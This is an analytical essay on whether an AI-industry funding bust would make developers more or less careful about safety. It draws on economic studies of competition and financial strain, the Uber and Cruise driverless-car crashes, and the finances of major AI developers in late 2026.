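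About 10% of the promising structures were in a race between teams, compared with 6% of the unpromising ones. Scientists took about 22 months to get from collecting the data to depositing an unpromising structure, and about two and a half months less for a promising one. The promising structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average promising structure was about as good as one at the 24th percentile of the unpromising ones.

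The main doubt is that important proteins may be harder to solve. When Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups cared less about being first, and published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. If difficulty explained the quality gap, the gap should have been just as large in these groups, but it was smaller. In a survey experiment across several fields, researchers worked faster and did fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

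Rushing may not explain the whole gap in quality, however. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the promising ones were still worse by about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in speed was small enough to be due to chance.

Actual races can't explain most of the gap either, because about nine in ten of the promising structures had no recorded rival. If competition caused the gap, most of these scientists were guarding against rivals who never appeared or who dropped out without leaving a record. After a bust, AI developers might likewise keep hurrying until they had good evidence that their rivals had slowed down.

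The scientists were also competing for a fairly modest prize. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that winners got more attention than losers, but teams that were beaten were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If a prize like this is enough to make scientists rush, a bust could remove much of the prize in the AI race and still leave developers with a reason to hurry.

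### Customers who want a lenient test

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves the testing to private garages. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. A garage that loses a customer can lose repair work worth far more than the test fee, which was $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere.

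Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, comparing garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles. After adjusting for neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage, they found that each extra garage nearby raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed because of each extra rival. The first rival had about three times the effect of the average one, and the effect faded out at around the sixth. If AI developers behaved the same way, losing one of six would improve safety only a little, and much less than losing one of the last two.

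Garages with many competitors nearby might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues also looked at garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police force or a power company. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

The other comparison was between older and newer cars, which had different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made them harder to pass dishonestly. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points but had almost no effect on that of newer ones. A slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the effect of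 competition. If the same is true of AI, rules that make safety tests harder to fake could matter more than the number of developers that survive a bust.

New garages were often close to failure. 40% stopped testing in their first year, and another 34% in their second. Each extra rival raised a new garage's pass rate by 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established one. This supports the pessimistic view, because competition raised pass rates most at the weakest businesses. But a new garage with no rivals nearby passed 0.96 points fewer cars than an established one. By these figures, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals nearby. Bennett and colleagues point out that new garages were less likely to survive a fine or the loss of their licence. A struggling AI developer may also have more to fear from penalties than a rich one, if someone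 can impose them.

Competition explains only a small part of the cheating by garages, so removing a few rivals would not have stopped it. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies, which estimated that garages using an older type of emissions test fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

The garages' customers wanted them to cut corners, whereas most people who pay for an AI model don't want a dangerous one, though some may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. The garages may be more like the outsiders who test AI models. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. The companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings, just as an AI developer might choose and pay its own testers. A bust that left testers competing for fewer clients could make them more lenient,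 even if the developers were racing less.

### Profits, debt and accidents

Financial strain also seems to make companies less careful. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that they had higher rates of accidents and less serious incidents when their profits were lower. The pattern was stronger among the smaller ones.

The United States deregulated its airlines during this period. Rose describes a concern at the time that American jets owed their good safety record to the old regulations, which had suppressed price competition. Deregulation makes a link between profits and accidents harder to interpret, since an airline with low profits may also have faced more competition. Bad management could also cause both losses and accidents, and an accident can itself reduce profits by frightening passengers away.

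Later research suggests that safety may not be worst when profits are lowest. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes researcher Madsen's analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their financial performance was either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's financial performance differed from its goal.

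The airlines at greatest risk were therefore those close to their goals, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they met them. If AI developers respond in the same way, the most dangerous one in a bust might be a company that needs one more good launch to secure its next round of funding. A company with no realistic hope of funding would have less to gain from rushing. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard is more dangerous when it still has a chance of winning.

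Researchers can separate the effects of a cash shortage from those of bad management by studying companies whose cash changes for reasons outside their control. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) did this for workplace injuries in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual injury survey (Carrier Management, 2016). Injury rates rose when shocks reduced a company's cash flow and fell when shocks increased it. Companies with more debt relative to their size also had higher injury rates.

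In an earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), Cohn and Wardlaw say they compared each workplace with itself over time. This matters because a company that owns steel mills may have both more debt and more injuries than one that owns offices, without the debt causing the injuries. They also report that cash shocks had a stronger effect on companies with more debt. The main doubt is whether the shocks changed only the money available for safety. A company that loses cash may also change how much work it does or who does it, and either could affect injuries.

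Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. If injuries caused some of that difference, cutting safety left even the owners worse off. These companies may have lacked the cash for a worthwhile investment, which is different from risk-shifting, where owners gain by taking risks with other people's money. An AI developer that had to pay its staff first could likewise drop tests it knew were worth the cost.

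Debt seems to make products less safe as well. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Some of the evidence comes from two events that cut cash flow across whole industries and that individual managers could hardly have caused.

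Kini and colleagues also compared companies by how much of their debt was due when the financial crisis began, and those with more debt due did worse. Companies often agree to due dates years in advance, so faults that managers already knew about are unlikely to explain the difference. This comparison is also the closest of these to an AI bust. Credit became scarce for everyone, but some companies needed money immediately while others could wait, just as an AI developer with two months of runway would need money sooner than one with two years.

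Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they happen only when a company notices a defect and acts on it, or a regulator forces it to. They would understate the harm from debt if companies short of money are slower to admit defects, and overstate it if regulators watch those companies more closely.

### Distress, creditors and bankruptcy

A company's behaviour may change again when it goes bankrupt. Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines' quality, measured by mishandled baggage and late flights, was lower in financial distress than in bankruptcy. Poor service can also cause distress by driving customers away, and they tried to account for this in their estimates. Distressed airlines also priced their tickets more aggressively, which is consistent with trying to win customers and raise cash quickly. An AI developer close to failure might cut its prices for the same reason, and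 so put more pressure on its healthier rivals.

Bankruptcy may have helped airlines because American courts usually stop creditors from collecting their debts while a company reorganises, which leaves it more cash to run its business. If so, the riskiest time for an AI developer would be the months before bankruptcy, while its managers are still trying to avoid it. However, passengers notice late flights and lost bags immediately, so an airline might fix those problems without spending any more on safety.

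Evidence on workplace injuries suggests that companies can become less safe when creditors gain more power over them. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders more power even if the company never goes bankrupt. Workers at these companies then suffered more injuries and illnesses, which the paper attributes to lenders' pressure to cut costs. Earlier research had focused on the benefits of monitoring by creditors.

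These results are compatible if creditors protect whatever brings in revenue. Airline passengers care whether they arrive on time, but most customers don't know how many workers a company has injured. Customers don't see most of an AI developer's safety tests either, so lenders who took control of the developer might cut the tests to save money. They would have a stronger reason to keep the tests if they expected an accident before the company repaid them.

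### Lower future profits at banks

A bank can have reason to be careful even if someone else would cover its losses. A banking licence is valuable when it brings in profits that outsiders can't easily compete away. Economists call this the bank's charter value, and it is part of what the bank loses if it fails. Deposit insurance weakens the other restraints on a bank, because depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to avoid a risky one. Those restraints are weaker still if every bank pays the same rate for the insurance, because a risky bank then pays no more than a safe one.

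Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It can make safe loans that will be worth 104, or risky loans that are equally likely to be worth 112 or 90. The risky loans are worth less on average (101), but the deposit insurer bears the loss if they are worth only 90.

| Charter value | Owners get from safe loans | Owners get from risky loans, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |

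With a charter value of 10, the owners get 14 from safe loans. The risky loans give them an even chance of 22 or nothing, an average of 11, so they choose the safe ones. If the charter value falls to 2, they choose the risky loans.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after working well for most of its history. He argued that growing competition had reduced charter values, and that banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital to absorb losses. An earlier working paper with the same title tests this on 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, Keeley measured charter value by the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value. He found that banks became riskier as their charter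 values fell.

Causation could partly run the other way, because investors may mark down a bank that has already made bad loans. Banks also faced many other changes during those years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of competition. Later studies of charter value and risk have had mixed results, so Keeley's work is better evidence that lower expected profits can make banks reckless than that they usually do.

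A bust could raise a surviving AI developer's expected profits by removing rivals, but it could also lower them by weakening demand or making capital more expensive. If the second effect were larger, developers would have less future business to protect and more reason to gamble. This need not conflict with the finding that a smaller prize encourages care, because the value of that future business, called charter value, is part of what a developer stands to lose.

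### Weighing the two kinds of pressure

The studies point to opposite effects from different parts of a bust:

| What a bust might change | Where researchers looked | Likely effect on care | Who bore most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller prize attracts fewer teams | Protein structures | More care | Other scientists |
| Fewer rivals | Car emissions tests | More care | The public, through dirtier air |
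| Less cash | Airlines and workplaces | Less care | Passengers and workers |
| More debt due soon | Product recalls | Less care | Customers |
| Lower future profits | Banks | Less care | The deposit insurer |

These effects can't be added together because the fit between a protein structure and its data, a car's chance of passing a test and a factory's injury rate have no common unit. Even with a common unit, researchers would have to decide how many lost rivals are equivalent to, say, a halving of a company's cash.

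The evidence on financial strain fits a sudden change better than the evidence on competition does. Cohn and Wardlaw observed workplaces as their owners gained or lost cash, and Kini and colleagues observed companies as a crisis began. The studies of competition mostly compare different projects or places, so they are less useful for judging how quickly a company becomes more careful when its rivals disappear. Managers who learned to rush when they had many competitors might keep rushing after some of them are gone.

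However, comparing weak companies with strong ones can't show how a whole industry changes in a downturn. Even if indebted companies cut safety more than their rivals, the average company might cut it only slightly, or not at all. The industry-wide shocks that Kini and colleagues used resemble a bust more closely, but they too are more informative about which companies suffered most than about the average company.

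The garages allow a rough comparison of the two pressures, because some had both rivals and a high risk of failure. Bennett and colleagues estimate that five nearby rivals raise an established garage's pass rate by about 0.4 points compared with having none, while two rivals raise a new garage's by about 0.6. Suppose a bust cut a developer's rivals from five to two but left it as fragile as a new garage. Competition would then affect its behaviour more than before, despite the fall in the number of rivals. But the new garage with two rivals would still have a lower pass rate than the established one with five, because new garages are stricter to begin with. Whether the developer became more careful overall would depend on whether it was similarly strict, and one that had been in business for years might not be.

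Airlines and employers that were short of money took less care even though they soon learned of any crash or injury. A developer that cut back on preventing a rare catastrophe might see no bad result for years, so the same financial pressure could lead it to cut more than they did.

Mistakes could often be corrected, too. Hill and Stein found that later teams eventually recovered most of the quality that the first scientists had lost by rushing, usually by running a completely new experiment. They estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971. The damage from an AI catastrophe might be impossible to repair. But the developer might be among the victims, whereas a garage owner who passed a dirty car at inspection breathed only a tiny share of the pollution. Managers who took the danger seriously would therefore have a reason for restraint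 that the garages lacked, even if their companies were close to failure.

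## Driverless cars before and after their funding fell

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for a bust among AI developers. In the late 2010s, many well-funded companies raced to put AI in control of cars on public roads, and in the early 2020s several of their backers withdrew. Investigators have described two serious crashes in detail, one from before funding began to fall and one from after.

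### How the field shrank

Argo AI shows how much money the driverless-car race attracted and how quickly that money could disappear. According to Quartz, Ford committed $1 billion over five years in February 2017, and Volkswagen agreed in June 2020 to add $2.6 billion. By July 2020, Argo was worth $7.5 billion. Its rivals included Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016; Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009; and Uber's driverless unit. Carmakers were then promoting self-driving technology as something that could transform their industry, according to CUNY (2022).

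Uber left first, selling its unit to Aurora, another driverless start-up, in December 2020. Ford and Volkswagen announced Argo's closure in October 2022. SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022) reported that Argo had raised $3.6 billion, which matches the two companies' commitments. However, Volkswagen provided $1.6 billion of that by handing over a European business rather than cash. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion. GM funded Cruise's robotaxis (driverless taxis) until December 2024. Of the four, only Waymo still runs a robotaxi service, though it has other rivals, such as Tesla and Amazon's Zoox.

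Ford left partly because it lost confidence in driverless cars as a business. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that nobody had found a profitable business model at scale. *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) quoted another Ford executive, Doug Field, who thought that building a robotaxi for dense cities was harder than putting a man on the moon. Ford moved its resources to electric cars. An AI developer that lost funding but still believed in its technology might try much harder to stay in the race.

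Argo's owners, Ford and Volkswagen, also absorbed some of its staff and technology. Uber's self-driving unit went to a competitor, which is more dangerous in the basic race model if it helps a runner-up catch the leader.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's driverless unit had more than 1,000 staff, and its Tempe centre alone had 40 test cars, but the unit had no safety department or formal safety plan.

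The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had reported seeing pedestrians do this. With 1.2 seconds left, the system registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard at all if a crash had become unavoidable.

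That left the operator, who was in the driver's seat streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there as contributing factors.

About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming Volvo's sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10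 mph in the other three.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later with many more safeguards:

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in each car | One | Two |
| Checks on the operator's attention | Recorded video that supervisors rarely watched | Immediate alerts to the operator and a supervisor |
| Volvo's automatic braking | Off when Uber's system was driving | On |
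| Uber's own emergency braking | Delayed, and withheld if a crash was unavoidable | No deliberate delay, and used even to soften a crash |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Separate safety department | No | Yes |

Uber made these changes two years before it sold the unit and almost four years before Argo closed, so the later contraction cannot explain them. Some of them also cost money, since a second operator doubles the staff needed for each hour of testing. Uber expected to finish introducing a full safety management system in 2024, but it sold the unit long before then. A company that runs short of money might keep a cheap fix, such as a change to its braking software, and abandon a reform that takes five years.

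Uber's decision to drop the second operator looks like corner-cutting, since the company gave up a safeguard to test more cars. But it might have done the same without rivals, and none of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions competition. In a separate statement, the board's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Uber decided it did not need a dedicated observer because testing was going so well. A company with no rivals could become complacent in the same way. The crash is stronger evidence that a well-funded company can be careless than that competition makes companies careless.

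### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise kept growing while other companies left the field. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and obtained permits for Phoenix that September, a month before Argo closed. These dates come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. Liedtke (2023) reports in *GM’s Mary Barra set on ‘righting the ship’ at Cruise* that the same regulator had approved an expansion of Cruise's robotaxi service.

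On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise explained that the car had registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. Luu, who published notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, adds that Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet in this situation. This one stopped sooner only because it detected a fault in a wheel sensor.

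The next day, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused to do so. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, and in November Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators clearly what had happened. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials, but the staff who attended did not mention it. They tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. According to Luu, an employee told a colleague after one meeting that no regulator had realised the car had moved again. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead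 anyone, and blamed poor leadership and judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

The law firm's report does link Cruise's plans to expand with its response to the crash. Early news stories wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision when it was seeking to expand in San Francisco, and executives became preoccupied with correcting them. A footnote quotes GM's annual report, which said that Cruise aimed to deliver its service "as soon as possible" but that safety would set the pace.

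None of this shows that the pressure to expand caused the crash or led anyone to skip a test. Quinn Emanuel did not examine the safety of Cruise's cars or operations. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash, concluded it could not assign a single root cause. The decision to keep the fleet running also does not show whether Vogt and West were thinking about rivals.

News coverage could leave a different impression. CBT News wrote that the report revealed pervasive problems with Cruise's culture, which readers might take to include its engineering. Luu read five news stories about the report and suspected that the writers of four of them had not read it. Cruise may have taken risks because it was racing Waymo, but that is an inference from the timing and the company's ambitions.

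Cruise's own cuts came after the crash. CBT News reported that its founders and nine other leaders left and that it laid off 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after the crash. The crash probably contributed to the loss of funding, so anyone who simply compared Cruise's safety with its funding could easily reverse cause and effect.

### What might explain the difference with Waymo

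Waymo took about 11 years from its start at Google to open a driverless taxi service to the public, near Phoenix in 2020, while Cruise took eight years from its founding to its first driverless service. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, had the money to wait. But Waymo also launched first, so any extra care it took may have come as much from its lead as from Alphabet's money.

A wealthy owner was not enough to keep the other companies in the race or to make them careful. Two of the world's largest carmakers backed Argo but closed it. Cruise's owner, GM, did encourage more openness. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging, and the third included it after GM, by Luu's account, urged the company to be more thorough. GM had more at stake than Cruise would have had alone because it had a large car business to protect. But Cruise ran largely independently,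 and GM's caution came late.

Waymo publishes comparisons between its cars' crash rates and those of human drivers. These help to show how safe its cars are, but not whether Waymo would be less careful if it were short of money. In Santa Monica, one of its cars hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The federal road-safety regulator opened an evaluation of that crash on 28 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

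Regulation may explain some of the difference in how companies behaved. When Uber's car crashed, Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing driverless cars with an operator inside. Its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. California's permit requirement did not prevent Cruise's crash, but it gave officials a way to stop the service. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also faced a possible fine of $1.5 million for leaving out details of the crash and offered to pay $75,000. Both sums were tiny compared with what companies were spending on the race. Losing the permit was much more serious, and it would have been worse still for a company that needed the fares to survive.

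Rules can also encourage the wrong kind of improvement. California makes companies report how often their driving systems disengage. The NTSB describes the criticism that a company could lower this number by letting the system keep driving in situations it handles badly. The temptation to do so would probably be stronger in a bust if investors used such figures to choose which company to rescue.

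The contraction did not visibly make Cruise more cautious. About a year after Argo closed, Cruise was still trying to expand and refused to ground its fleet. This does not refute the hopeful view, because Argo may not have been the rival that worried Cruise. Waymo was still competing, and in the basic race model the loss of a distant competitor changes nothing. Cruise's case does not give the pessimistic view much support either, since there is no sign that the company was close to running out of money before the crash.

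Visible accidents had a clearer effect. After a fatal crash, Uber brought back the second operator and reorganised its safety work, while it still had money and many rivals. Investigators could reconstruct the crash almost second by second and identify the missing safeguards. Frontier developers might not get such a clear warning if, for example, a criminal misused one of their models months after its release.

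Serious accidents are also too rare to show how funding affects safety. Cruise described its October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. One injury in five million miles is consistent with a true rate from about one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million, so Cruise's injury record would not have revealed a doubling of the danger after a funding cut.

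Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of money from that of their other differences. Waymo and Cruise had different owners, managers and technology, and one may have been luckier. Argo closed, so it has no later conduct to compare with its earlier conduct. Nobody can know whether Vogt and West would have decided differently about the fleet if Argo had still been competing with them.

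## Which developers would survive, and on whose money

By early December 2026, the fall in AI share prices had not become a bust. The Nasdaq 100 briefly stood 20% below its recent high on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). The broader S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% from its October record when Fakti.bg published *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026). By 1 December it had regained a little over half of that loss, based on the closing price in The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Anthropic's shares had dropped below their $83 offer price but were 45% above it on 3 December, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

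Spending on AI was still growing fast. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because some chip contracts had slipped into 2027, according to *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. J.P. Morgan expects AI capital spending to almost double in 2027, to nearly $1.4 trillion, and to grow much more slowly from 2028, according to CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test* (2026).

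Investors had become harder to please, though. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion after seeking $1.4 trillion. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the giant cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reported that the cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, Alphabet or SpaceX reached a record in late November.

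### Who pays for each developer

The table sorts the main developers by whose money they would need in a bust. An asterisk marks figures from sources the press did not identify.

| Exposure | Developer | Where its money comes from | Revenue and result, July to September 2026 | Compute commitments or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside capital | OpenAI | Investors and customers | $10bn, operating loss of $10.9bn* | About $750bn by the end of the decade |
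| Needs outside capital | Anthropic | Customers, public shareholders and some of its suppliers | $17bn, operating loss of $567m | $518bn, most of which it cannot cancel |
| Has other profitable businesses | Google | Alphabet's other businesses | Part of Alphabet's results | Alphabet raised its spending plans again in July |
| Has other profitable businesses | Meta | Advertising, plus up to $95bn of new shares it hopes to sell | Part of Meta's results | Spent more last quarter than its operations brought in |
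| Has other profitable businesses | xAI | Its owner SpaceX, which sells satellite internet and rents out compute | $7.6bn, net profit of $431m (SpaceX's AI unit) | SpaceX expects $35–40bn of capital spending in the fourth quarter |
| Might get state support | Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance | Games, shopping, advertising and other businesses | Part of each group's results | Tencent plans at least 30bn yuan of chips in 2027, and Alibaba spends more* |

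OpenAI looks the most exposed. *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) describes documents showing its quarterly results, which continue a pattern of losses from 2025. That year, OpenAI spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The company says it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover three years of operating losses at the latest rate.

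OpenAI has signed up for $750 billion of computing. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion a year until the end of 2030, four years of revenue plus the $130 billion would come to $330 billion, less than half of that commitment, and it would have staff to pay too. OpenAI therefore needs rapid growth, generous investors or suppliers willing to renegotiate. Growth has stalled for now. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, whose story Hindustan Times carried, that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that the $50 billion was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before it reported that figure.

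Anthropic is in better shape than its headline loss suggests. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so they become more valuable as the company does, and accountants record the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million. It held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and then raised $81 billion in its share sale. Chip and cloud companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, as Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026) reported.

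Anthropic is vulnerable because its costs are fixed but its income can fall. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) puts the computing that Anthropic has promised to buy, and largely can't cancel, at $518 billion. That is about seven and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reaches $807 billion, but it includes agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. Most customers pay by use and can stop at will, and five of them bring in about a quarter of the revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

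Google and Meta have large profits from other businesses, but they too are spending more than they take in. Alphabet raised its spending plans even though investors disliked it, judging by SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that Meta's sale of new shares would be its largest ever. Of the five companies PYMNTS counted, only Microsoft paid for its latest quarter's buildout with operating cash.

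But these companies can stop needing outside money much more easily than OpenAI can. Together, the five spent $31.8 billion more than their operating cash. Cutting capital spending by 14% would close that gap and still leave such spending at nearly twice the previous year's level. The cut would leave nothing for dividends, and it would be enough only if operating cash holds up. It might not, because some of that cash comes from AI developers that rent the five companies' computers.

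xAI is hard to place. SpaceX put $16.4 billion into AI in the third quarter, according to CNA's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, while its satellite-internet division made an operating profit of only $2.4 billion by Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. The AI unit did turn a profit, and SpaceX expects its total revenue to jump again in early 2027, as The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* (2026) reported. But most of the AI unit's revenue comes from renting computing to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic could not pay, xAI's owner would lose income too.

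Companies across the industry have links like this. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved roughly $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt, tied to $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. Nvidia alone has guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations. A company that can easily pay its own bills can therefore still suffer badly when a customer fails.

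### What happens to a failed developer's staff and chips

A developer can drop out of the race while its people stay in it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had been building leading chatbots, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before, so its first problem was probably the lack of a workable business, not a lack of cash. It left the frontier and carried on as a smaller company selling to businesses, while Microsoft gained a team that could build models in-house.

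Chips can pass to other developers just as easily. SpaceX built its data centres partly for xAI's model, Grok, which has lagged behind rivals' models. CNA describes SpaceX's AI business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's. SpaceX did not fail and still develops Grok, but it now supplies compute to Anthropic and Google, the companies it set out to beat.

If OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed, fewer chips would need a new owner, because both companies rent much of their compute. The data centre owners would keep those chips and look for other tenants. According to Hindustan Times' account of the filing, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it.

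A rival could not take control of Anthropic just by buying its shares on the stock market. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the board. The company must also weigh a public purpose, the responsible development of AI, against its shareholders' interests. These rules might let its managers refuse a buyer they thought reckless, but they can't stop staff from accepting jobs elsewhere or provide the money the company needs to keep operating.

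A bust may reduce the number of companies but leave the survivors more evenly matched, which is the dangerous outcome in the basic race model.

### If only the giants remain

In one scenario, the developers that need outside capital fail or sell themselves, and a few giants carry on. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nasdaq 100 Has Worst Week Since 2020 On AI Drama*, thinks the giant cloud companies could even gain from a slower build-out, because they already own many of the data centres. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s fits this scenario, since many of the companies that had built the networks went bankrupt.

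A short bust probably wouldn't put OpenAI or Anthropic out of business. Each had more than $100 billion at last count, and Anthropic nearly covers its operating costs. A year-long funding shortage might force them to train less, but they would fail only if the shortage lasted longer or customers spent less. Heavily indebted companies that rent out chips, such as CoreWeave, would be more likely to fail first.

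Even then, the number of frontier developers might not fall much. The United States has five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If Microsoft absorbed OpenAI and Amazon absorbed Anthropic, there would still be five. If Google bought Anthropic instead, there would be four, and Google's lead would probably grow.

The companies at risk in this scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also among the technical leaders, while Meta and xAI have much more secure income. In the hopeful version of the basic model, the runner-up fails and the leader can relax. That would require the bust to eliminate one strong developer and leave a gap between the remaining strong ones. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that it would be so selective.

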